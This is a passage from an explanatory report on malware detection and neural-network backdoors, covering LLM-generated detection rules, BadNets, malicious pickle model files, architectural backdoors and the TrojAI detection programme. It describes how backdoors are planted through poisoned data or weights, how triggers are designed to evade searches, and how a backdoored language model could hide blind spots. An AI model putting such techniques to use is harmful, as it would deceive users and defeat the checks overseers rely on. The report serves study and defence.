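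RuleLLM groups similar pieces of malicious code and has a language model (GPT-4o in the main test) write a rule for what the pieces in each group have in common. The model then revises and merges the rules. Finally, a program tries to compile each rule and returns any error messages to the model, which has up to five attempts to repair the rule. The model's rules had a recall of 56.8% without RuleLLM's additions and 84.3% with only the compiler check added.

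The finished set of 763 rules had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8% on 1,633 malicious and 500 harmless packages. Existing YARA rules had a recall of 23.4% and existing Semgrep rules had a recall of 32.0%, but most of these rules were written for other kinds of threat.

The precision of 85.2% is this high only because three-quarters of the packages were malicious. A recall of 91.8% means that about 1,499 malicious packages were detected, so the precision implies about 260 false alarms. Only 500 packages were harmless, which puts the false positive rate at about 52%. The accuracy of 81.4% that Zhang and colleagues report fits this calculation. The harmless packages were among the most popular in the Python ecosystem, so a developer using the whole set would get false alarms on about half of them.

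RuleLLM prompts the model to look for file operations, network requests and encryption, all of which are common in harmless packages. Harmless packages were also about seven times as long as malicious ones, which gives a rule more chances to match. The rules varied a lot in quality. Of the 452 YARA rules, 278 had a precision of about 98%, while 127 of all 763 rules matched no malware. RuleLLM checks that a rule compiles, but Trident also discards every rule that flags a known harmless file. Adding that step to RuleLLM would probably remove many false alarms but lower recall somewhat.

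*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) reports a similar problem with rules written in Sigma, a format for searching computer logs. Further training on Sigma rules raised a language model's overall score from 4.61 to 8.17, but well-formed rules could still be poor at detection. Another language model did part of the scoring, and human experts have not yet checked the rules.

### Written rules from a learned system

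In Trident and RuleLLM, a learned system writes conditions and actions in code, like the written rule for phone apps at the start of the report. These rules have some of the advantages of hand-written ones. An analyst can delete a faulty rule without affecting the others, as with signatures. A rule also gives the same answer each time and runs without a language model.

Although a person can read any one of Trident's 8,648 rules, reading them all would take 288 hours at two minutes each. A rule's name can also suggest something its condition does not test. For example, Saul and colleagues found rules meant to detect random file names, which malware often uses. The rule language cannot test for randomness, so Gemini had written patterns such as "five to ten lower-case letters, then .exe", which also match the names of many ordinary programs.

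Someone reading the rules will also probably not notice if the model has a blind spot for some kind of malware, because no rule will cover that malware. Such a blind spot could be created on purpose with a backdoor in the language model, as the section on sleeper agents discusses.

### What a stated reason can prove

Reports like Ire's seem to make a verdict checkable because they include reasons and references to the code. Checking the verdict requires establishing both whether a stated reason is true of the program and whether that reason produced the verdict.

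Language models' explanations can be checked against the code, and the results so far are fairly good. *AsmRAG* (2026) split 500 explanations of malware into 2,148 separate claims and found that the code fully supported 91.1% of them, partly supported 6.3% and did not support 2.6%. Claims about details such as loops and constants were almost never invented. Invented claims were mostly about the malware's behaviour, which is what analysts most want to know about. For example, some named a protocol for contacting the attacker's server that could not be identified from the code. A language model did most of the checking, although a human reverse engineer independently labelled 200 of the claims.

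*Is Knowing It's Malicious Enough?* (2025) calls this kind of checking "auditing" and distinguishes it from writing a plausible summary. An auditor has to tie each claim to evidence in the program and be willing to overturn the original alarm. Ire's validator tries to do only the first part, tying claims to evidence, automatically.

It is much harder to find out whether a reason produced the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. The explanation is more text that fits the input and the verdict, so it can describe the program accurately and still omit what determined the verdict.

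Choi tested an alternative in which the stated claims do determine the verdict. The model lists claims about a program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula adds them up:

score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model reports suspicious function calls at severity 4 (2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75), a possible way to survive a restart at severity 3 (2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0) and a trusted signature at severity 3 (−1.5 × 1.0 = −1.5). The score is 3.25. Choi set a separate threshold for each model, so this score counts as "suspicious" for GLM-5.2 (threshold 3.025) but "benign" for Gemini 2.5 Flash (threshold 6.1). Anyone can repeat the calculation from the stored claims, with the same weights or different ones, even after a company has withdrawn the model.

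On 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, direct verdicts from all six models were more accurate than the formula's verdicts, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. Choi chose the category weights by hand, so a better formula might narrow the gap. The direct verdicts may also draw on evidence that the models do not put into claims. When Choi removed certain indicators from the evidence, recall fell less for direct verdicts than for the formula, which fits this explanation.

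Some of that evidence could be a shortcut. In Choi's collection, 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. A classifier that used only the type of processor a program was built for would have averaged 86.9% across the malicious and harmless Windows files. A language model's verdict could rely on the same clue even if its justification lists network functions that are in the code. Direct verdicts also did better than the formula within each processor type, so this clue does not explain the difference between them. However, a reader could not tell from the justification whether the model had used the clue.

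How much this matters depends on the verdict. If a report states that a program shuts down antivirus software and an analyst confirms it in the code, there is good reason to block the program, whatever led the model to flag it, because the decision now rests on evidence that a person has checked. An analyst can't confirm a "benign" verdict in the same way, because no single function shows that a program is harmless, and the reasons given amount to a statement that the model found nothing malicious. Anyone relying on such verdicts needs to know how often they are wrong on similar files, and Ire's results on the hard files show how high that rate can be.

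## BadNets: a neural network with a hidden rule and no malicious code

The detectors in the previous sections look for harmful behaviour that somebody wrote into a program. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a neural network can have harmful behaviour that nobody wrote into its code. The three New York University researchers trained a network to recognise American traffic signs. It worked about as well as an ordinary network on signs without stickers, but it usually classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, although its code contained no condition about stickers.

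BadNets considers a customer who cannot afford to train a large network. The customer might design the architecture, pay an outside company to train it, and accept the weights if the network does well on test images the company has never seen. Or the customer might download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. In both cases the attacker is whoever trained the network. An attacker who has to keep the customer's architecture can hide the rule only in the weights.

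### Digits and traffic signs

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right-hand corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data by adding copies of some images with the bright pixel and a wrong label. In one version, each attack targeted one digit and one wrong answer, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. On images without the trigger, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

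In a harder version, the network had to classify every marked digit as the next one up. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that activate the backdoor, was 99.4%. The error rate on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the honestly trained network's 0.50%. The attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were marked.

The traffic-sign network learned from 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

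| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

For the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, which the averages don't show. Someone with a clean network for comparison might have noticed the fall, but a customer who pays for training usually doesn't have one.

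Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The stickers in the training images had been added digitally, so the backdoor did not depend on exact pixels. However, one photograph does not show how well the trigger works in other light or from other angles.

### Why marked samples produce a condition

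A classifier with two yes/no features is enough to show the mechanism. Let x₁ be 1 if the sign is a red octagon and x₂ be 1 if it has a yellow sticker. The classifier works like the one for phone apps, and its output is the probability that the sign is a stop sign. Suppose that w₁ is 8 and the bias b is −4:

| Sign | x₁ | x₂ | Output if w₂ = 0 | Output if w₂ = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
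| Speed-limit sign | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An attacker adds stop signs with stickers to the training data and labels them "speed limit", so their target output is 0. If w₂ starts at 0, the classifier outputs 0.98 for these samples, and the slope for w₂ is (0.98 − 0) × 1, so gradient descent lowers w₂. It also lowers w₁ and b, but training on the clean stop signs raises them again. The clean signs don't affect w₂, because x₂ is 0 for all of them, which makes their slope for w₂ zero. The learned rule amounts to "a red octagon is a stop sign unless it has a sticker", since only such a rule gives a low loss on both groups.

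For the same reason, accuracy on a clean test set does not reveal the backdoor. The classifier multiplies w₂ by zero for every sign without a sticker, so the two versions in the table give identical outputs on clean signs, no matter how many are tested.

A real network receives pixels instead of a ready-made sticker feature, so it must also learn to detect the sticker. Gu and colleagues found signs of this. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of neurons (the units of a network) in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains that large networks have many redundant neurons, which leave room for an extra rule. The extra rule and the ordinary task still share some weights,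 which may be why clean accuracy changed slightly in the experiments.

Someone who saw the backdoor cause a mistake might take it for an ordinary error, because even the traffic-sign network without the backdoor misclassified about one clean stop sign in ten.

### What survived retraining

In the last experiment, a user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trains new final layers on clean Swedish images. This common method takes less time and data than training a whole network.

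| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The backdoored network, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The backdoored network, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

A user who compared the first two networks on clean signs would have chosen the backdoored one. The neurons that responded to the trigger were in the layers that the user kept, and they still responded to it on Swedish signs. Their activity disrupted the new final layers, which had not been trained on it. The trigger therefore still reduced accuracy, but the attacker could no longer choose the wrong answer. The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average drop of 25%, which fits the version strengthened by a factor of 20. Without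 strengthening, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points.

Retraining worked much better as a defence in another early study. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts. The printed 4 was the trigger, and the attacker chose which digit the network should label it as. The attack success rate was 99.2%, and average accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without the hidden rule. After further training on 12,000 handwritten digits, the attack success rate fell to 5.9%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

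The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues continued to train the network on its original task, whereas the Swedish user left the layers that detected the trigger unchanged. A printed 4 also looks much like a handwritten one, so ordinary training images probably helped correct the backdoor. Clean training sets contain nothing that looks like a yellow sticker, so a defender has less reason to expect that retraining on clean images will remove that backdoor.

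Liu and colleagues also tried to stop triggers before they reached the network. A filter for unusual inputs caught 99.8% of the printed digits but also rejected 12.2% of the handwritten ones. Another method passed each image through a second network trained to reproduce only handwritten digits. This second network distorted the printed digits enough to disable 90.2% of the triggers, but accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points.

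### The same backdoor in code and in weights

A programmer could give a traffic-sign program the same behaviour with a written rule:

```
if a stop sign has a yellow sticker
then return "speed limit"
```

The table compares how the usual tools handle the two versions. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests run. A file hash is a checksum of a whole file, which changes if anyone alters the file. In a reproducible build, several people compile the same source code and check that they get the same file.

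| Tool | Backdoor in written code | Backdoor in weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scan | Finds a backdoor that analysts have seen before | Finds only a copy of a known bad file | Training the same backdoor again usually produces different numbers |
| Static analysis | Shows the condition and the action | Shows the same layers and operations as in an honest network | Many weights jointly produce the condition, and none has the label "sticker" |
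| Dynamic analysis | Shows the hidden branch if the run includes the trigger | Shows a wrong label if the run includes the trigger | Both need the trigger, but a wrong label can pass for an ordinary error |
| Code review | A reader can find the two lines | A reader finds only standard code for running a network | Nobody wrote the condition down |
| Test coverage | Shows that no test has run the second line | Shows full coverage after a single image | Every image goes through the same operations |
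| File hash | Shows whether the file is the one the publisher released | Shows the same | A hash compares bytes, whatever they mean |
| Reproducible build | Shows that the program comes from source code that people can read | Shows that the weights come from particular data and training code, if the publisher releases both | The data may contain marked samples, so someone has to check them too |

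More testing does not solve the coverage problem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each were only black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. Gu and colleagues suggested inspecting the parts of a network that are never active during testing. However, a neuron can be inactive for harmless reasons, and a backdoor can use neurons that also respond to clean images. The TrojAI section describes later methods that analyse weights or try to reconstruct triggers.

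Hashes work equally well for code and weights if people check them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which was then a popular source of trained networks and had 39 models. They found that 22 linked entries had no hash. Another model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash. Even a correct hash offers no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor.

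Reproducing a training run exactly is possible, at least for small networks. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, fixed the random numbers used in training, switched off operations whose results can vary between runs, and got weights identical to the last bit. But a customer who outsources training because it is expensive will not want to pay for a second run.

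A backdoor in a network's weights can do less by itself than one in code. Jin and colleagues describe conventional Trojans as stealing private data or giving an attacker control of a computer. The traffic-sign network can only return a wrong label, and the harm depends on how the rest of the car's software uses that label.

### Malicious code in model files

An attacker might tamper with three parts of a downloaded model: the architecture, the weights and the loading code, which turns the file into a working network. Microsoft also distinguishes a language model's code from its weights, and recommends conventional security practices and malware scanners as the first line of defence for the code.

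With some file formats, loading a model means running a program. Many models use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore do harm as soon as someone loads it, before the network has classified anything.

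Researchers have found such files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes roughly 100 models with harmful payloads. One connected to an outside server when it loaded and gave whoever ran that server control of the user's computer. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded the model. Many other suspicious files only demonstrated the weakness, for example by opening the calculator.

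*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a variant of it, and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras software that lets a layer contain custom code.

In early 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. The files used an unusual type of compression, and their pickle instructions were broken partway through. The scanner stopped at the break, but Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the harmful ones at the beginning would already have run. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots that the models had been online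 for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a real attack.

Removing instructions from the file is a more thorough response than improving scanners. In September 2022, Hugging Face released Safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers, and independent auditors have since examined it. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building networks, now refuses by default to load pickle files that call functions outside a short approved list. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this restriction on 1,426 popular collections of model files that offered only pickle, and in 15.4% of them at least one model would not load. Some developers of other software therefore switch the restriction off.

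Pickle has become less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face collections with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 9.3% of similarly popular collections, counting only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Older pickle files remain online, so these figures do not show that people have stopped using them.

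Scanners for pickle files face the same trade-off as other malware detectors. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in one of Qin and colleagues' tests, because harmless models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Their own scanner, DITTO, traces a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and checks what each function is used for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. At these rates, if one model in a thousand were malicious, about 12% of the models DITTO flagged would be malicious. That would still be a large improvement over PickleScan, but Qin and colleagues assembled the test themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to DITTO.

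All these scanners look for harmful instructions, and the traffic-sign network has none. If someone saved it as a Safetensors file, the file would pass every check and load safely, but the network would still misclassify a stop sign that has a sticker on it.

### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also put a backdoor into the definition of the network's layers. This case falls between malicious code and a learned backdoor, because the hidden rule consists of ordinary mathematical operations but a person wrote it explicitly.

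Langford and colleagues showed how to build a detector for any chosen trigger from operations that have no weights, such as addition and taking the sign of a number. The detector does nothing on clean inputs, but it overrides or corrupts the network's output when the trigger appears. Because it has no weights, retraining cannot remove it, even if the user discards all the network's weights and starts again.

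They built twelve types, and in their tests all of them worked every time without lowering clean accuracy. Half of the types needed no more than about nine extra lines of code. The backdoored networks ended up with exactly the same weights as clean ones trained in the same way, whereas in BadNets the architecture is the same and the weights differ. This suggests that loading the weights into a clean copy of the architecture from a trusted source would be a simple remedy.

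Without a trusted copy, someone has to find the extra operations. Langford and colleagues gave 11 students two minutes to look for suspicious parts in each of several network definitions, and told them that some contained backdoors. The students found the backdoor in about 37% of the cases where there was one, and suspected something in 40% of the networks without one. The researchers call the study anecdotal because it was small, and a professional reviewer would have more than two minutes. Still, it suggests that a backdoor can be easy to overlook even when it is visible in principle.

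Better tools should help more here than with weights. Langford and colleagues recommend examining the compiled graph, a map of every operation the network performs, for paths that bypass the trainable layers. A defender can concentrate on the few places where the network handles its original input, its final output or another representation that an attacker could interpret without knowing the weights. Some harmless architectures also have unusual paths, so this check can produce false alarms.

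### Unreadable code and unreadable weights

Unreadable weights may not be a new problem. Most people receive software in compiled form, malware authors often scramble their code on purpose, and nobody can read a large program in machine code from beginning to end. Cohen's proof also rules out a perfect virus detector for ordinary programs. In some ways a network is easier to study than such a program. The traffic-sign network performs a limited amount of calculation and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise. Researchers can also record the activity of every neuron for any image, which is how Gu and colleagues found the ones that responded to the trigger.

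However, each machine-code instruction has a fixed meaning. An analyst can start from a suspicious action, such as connecting to an unknown server, and work backwards to the condition that triggers it. Scrambling the code slows this work, but a packed program has to unpack itself before it can run. The traffic-sign network has no suspicious action to start from, since "speed limit" is one of its intended answers, and running it does not make its weights more readable. Researchers have since developed other ways to search weights for hidden rules, and the section on proofs discusses the limits of such searches.

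Compiled programs also usually have source code, which a customer can request, have reviewed and compile again. Even an honest company that trains a network has no equivalent to provide, because it cannot read the learned rule either. The training data are the closest substitute, and a reviewer might well notice that photographs of stop signs with stickers on them are labelled "speed limit". But an attacker can also alter the weights directly and then supply clean data, so reviewing the data is a check on the weights only if someone also repeats the training and gets the same result.

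## TrojAI: a government programme to detect hidden behaviour in trained models

Someone who buys a trained network often gets only the weights, with no trustworthy training data and no clean copy for comparison. In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether such a buyer could still detect a backdoor. The name stands for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", where "trojan" means a backdoor. Research began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors too. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

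BadNets describes two routes by which a backdoor can reach a user, outsourced training and ready-made networks. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) adds a third, in which an outside party supplies poisoned data. TrojAI mostly examined finished models, so its methods don't require knowing how the backdoor got into the weights. The programme left out backdoors in the architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare a network's definition with the published design.

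### A blind test on thousands of models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the tests with several partners. During the programme, the test team produced 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

Each round of the competition dealt with one kind of task, such as recognising traffic signs. The test team published some of the models, labelled to show which had backdoors, for research teams to use in developing detectors. It kept the test models on a server that the researchers could not access. Research teams uploaded their detectors, and the server ran them without an internet connection. Each detector returned a probability that each model had a backdoor. In most rounds, the test team used another set of hidden models to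 check whether detectors were fitted too closely to the test models.

Keeping the models hidden also prevented researchers from solving the problem by hand, which mattered because the aim was an automatic tool. Later rounds had fewer published models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

It was hard to make the test fair because a network that often mistakes one sign for another may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. People can also construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. The test team therefore trained its models to be accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. Many of the backdoors also worked only under narrow conditions. For example, a coloured patch might work only on stop signs, only in one corner of the sign or only if it was red. Even so, false alarms were a major problem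 throughout the programme.

TrojAI at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the same loss as in the phone example. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor, the loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At a probability of 0.999, the loss is 6.9, although the verdict is equally wrong. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties. In one image round, a detector from Indiana University had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by outputting 0.5 for every model. Yet its ROC-AUC was 0.71, so it ranked backdoored models above clean ones more often than not.

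The programme later made ROC-AUC the main score, which removed the incentive to adjust probabilities. As with malware, most alarms could still be false if backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones.

### Weight analysis

A backdoor changes the weights, so it may leave a statistical trace even if no single weight looks suspicious. Weight analysis looks for this trace without running the model. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) works roughly as follows:

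1. Arrange the weights of each layer as a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers.
2. Calculate simple statistics, such as the largest weight, the mean and the standard deviation.
3. Calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions.
4. Do this for many models whose status is known, and train a classifier, such as boosted trees, to separate clean models from backdoored ones.
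5. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

Singular values can show when a layer responds more strongly to one input than another. For example, a layer that passes two inputs on unchanged has singular values of 1 and 1. If training makes it respond four times as strongly to one input, the values become 4 and 1. A strong response to a rare feature, such as a sticker, might stand out in the same way. Singular values also stay the same when someone reorders the network's neurons, which moves the weights without changing what the network does.

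A simpler check from the University of California San Diego examines only the last layer, where each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes the model label every sign as a speed limit sign, the "speed limit" row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so in most common architectures large positive weights build up in that row.

Suppose the rows for five labels add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

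Q = (4.0 − 1.3) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.9

With five values, a result above 0.71 counts as an outlier at the usual 5% significance level. The check is fast, but it relies on the trigger working on every class. A backdoor that affects only stop signs may not shift the sums enough for the check to detect it.

Weight analysis works best when the suspect model comes from a known starting point. Many TrojAI models were fine-tuned versions of public networks, so a detector could look for unusual changes from the original. One detector applied a logistic classifier directly to the weights and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on a round of fine-tuned traffic-sign networks.

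The same detector did much worse on networks from another competition, which were trained from random starting weights. Its ROC-AUC was 0.54 for networks that recognise digits and 0.44 for one type of traffic-sign network, no better than guessing. The same feature can end up in a different neuron in each of these networks, so weights in the same position are not comparable. Sorting the weights in each layer by value raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting discards the weights' positions, which are useful when the networks share a starting point. For one group of fine-tuned networks, sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

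In a test that used the same data and type of trigger, ICSI's detection accuracy also fell as the models got larger. A large network has more weights than a simple task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to tell from ordinary variation. An attacker who knows about weight analysis can also adjust the weights to look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the suspect network and searches for an input change that produces the wrong answer. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type, is based on the assumption that a backdoor makes the required change smaller. Making a network without a backdoor classify every sign as a speed-limit sign would require changing a large part of each image. The BadNets network classified most stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker.

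Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern p, which contains the new colours, and a mask m, which determines where they go. Each mask value is between 0, which leaves a pixel unchanged, and 1, which replaces it completely. For each pixel of an image x, the changed image x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

For a chosen label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

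average loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the changed image, and the average runs over a set of clean images. The loss is low if the network assigns label t to nearly all the changed versions. The second term penalises large triggers because |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how much trigger size matters relative to success in producing label t.

The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but changes the mask and pattern while keeping the network's weights fixed. The method then repeats the search for each remaining label.

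The result is one trigger size per label, and a backdoored label should have an unusually small one. Suppose the sizes for five labels are 110, 100, 90, 80 and 20 pixels. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 70. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 10. Neural Cleanse then calculates

anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

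The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. For the smallest trigger, the index is 70 ÷ 14.826, or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it would flag this trigger's label.

The recovered trigger is better evidence than a probability from weight analysis, because a buyer can add it to new images and see whether the network fails. But the method can miss many backdoors. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) presented a tool for producing backdoored models in large numbers and used it to train digit classifiers. Neural Cleanse found anomalies in only about 18% of them.

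A detector that searches for a small patch that works on every sign can miss several kinds of trigger. It may miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, for example, so it has to search each pair of original and target labels separately. Some TrojAI networks distinguished 120 types of sign, which gives 120 × 119, or 14,280, pairs. TrojAI also used colour filters that cover the whole image, which a search for a small patch is unlikely to recover.

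Later methods addressed some of these problems. K-Arm, from Purdue University and partners, works mostly on the labels whose triggers are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label fully. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the backdoored label remained larger than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a method that discarded large triggers early would have missed it. UNICORN lets the search change an image in ways other than replacing pixels, such as altering its frequencies, so it can recover more kinds of trigger.

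Text is harder to search because gradient descent needs small steps, and there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO instead gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being in the trigger and adjusts these probabilities in small steps. It then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. On 3,839 text models from three TrojAI rounds, half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

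An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a search for its trigger. The Indiana University team found that a backdoored network's output usually changes slowly around an input with the trigger, so a search that comes close can follow the slope to the trigger. The team then made backdoors that cause a steeper change around the trigger, and gradient-based searches failed to detect them. A search that finds no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

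### Detectors fitted to one round

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion is arguably the more successful approach, particularly for larger models. The table shows ROC-AUC for two rounds that illustrate why, both on object detection (locating several objects in one image).

| Detector | August 2022 round | February 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier on weights (best version) | 0.96 | 0.56 |
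| Trigger inversion (Purdue) | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The earlier round used one dataset and two architectures, so a classifier trained on the published models could learn what a backdoor looked like in those networks. The later round had several datasets and more architectures, and the classifier did little better than guessing. Trigger inversion looks for the behaviour itself, which depends less on the architecture. Weight analysis still had some value in the later round, where ICSI's detector, which uses statistics of the weights, had a ROC-AUC of 0.75.

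Detectors had ten minutes per model in the earlier round, but several existing trigger inversion methods needed 50 hours on average because they had to search so many combinations of objects and labels. ODSCAN, the Purdue team's method, dropped unpromising combinations early and took a few hundred seconds.

The test team also measured how well detectors transferred between rounds. It took three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran the detectors submitted to each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for the last round did well on that round but poorly on the earlier ones. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round, though still imperfectly.

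Detectors also often overfitted to the published models. In the last of these rounds, several early submissions from one team did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the published models but better on both hidden sets, the test models and a further set. Detectors did not do much better on the test models than on the further set, so teams had probably not learned the test answers through repeated submissions.

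Like the malware detectors in TESSERACT, a detector trained on last year's backdoors may fail on new ones, and someone who buys a single model has no set of similar models to train a detector on. Moving from images to text took even more work, because the general approach often carried over but the teams had to rebuild much of each detector.

Some methods did transfer without changes. A detector from the research institute SRI examined programs that navigate a grid and should avoid lava. It measured how small changes in what a program observes affect its choices, because a backdoored program often assigns too high a value to dangerous squares. After training on one grid world, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on another.

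### Malware detectors with a backdoor

Several TrojAI rounds tested networks that perform security tasks. A backdoor in a malware detector could make it classify a malicious file as harmless whenever the file contains the trigger. As with BadNets, tests on ordinary files would not reveal the backdoor.

| Round | What the network decides | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Whether a document is malicious | 135 numbers, such as the count of pages |
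| Android | Whether an app is malicious | A reduced set of DREBIN's features |
| Network traffic | Whether traffic controls infected computers | The first 784 bytes of a connection |
| Windows | Which packer somebody used on a malicious program | The raw bytes, read by MalConv |

The poisoned training data in the PDF, Android and network rounds had correct labels, so checking the labels would not have revealed the poisoning. This is harder for defenders than BadNets, where images of stop signs were labelled "speed limit".

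Performance varied widely between methods, even within one round. On the PDF detectors, ICSI's weight analysis had a ROC-AUC of 0.99, while a version from SRI that used histograms of the weights had only 0.67. Boston University's team measured which input features most influenced each network's output and trained a classifier on the results, which reached up to 0.99. The PDF networks had at most seven layers, which probably helped.

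The Android networks used the 2014 DREBIN dataset but not DREBIN's linear model, so nobody could read their learned rule from a list of weights. While preparing this round, the test team tried some existing detection methods to make sure the round would be difficult. The most successful method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on the hardest attack.

SRI later reached 0.99 in the Android round itself, so these backdoors could be detected. However, the competing teams had 120 published examples of clean and backdoored Android networks to learn from. A company that buys one malware detector from a supplier would not have these examples, so its position may be closer to that of the test team.

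The network-traffic round was harder. ICSI had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 and SRI had 0.71. With only 48 test models, the margin of error on each score is roughly ±0.15, so the detectors were better than guessing, but it is unclear by how much. The classifiers in this round were convolutional networks with 18 or 34 layers, much larger than the PDF networks.

In the Windows round, a backdoored MalConv tended to label any file containing the trigger as "UPX", a common packer. The network did not decide whether a file was malicious, so the error would do less harm than in a malware detector, but an analyst might waste time trying to unpack the file with the wrong tool.

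### Language models and unreliable triggers

The first language-model round produced perfect scores. BAIT, a method from the Purdue team, looks for the fixed text that the trigger makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger itself. Fine-tuning on a fixed text makes each word in it a very strong cue for the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every entry in the vocabulary (a word or part of a word) as the possible start of that text. It adds each one to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text each time and with high probability.

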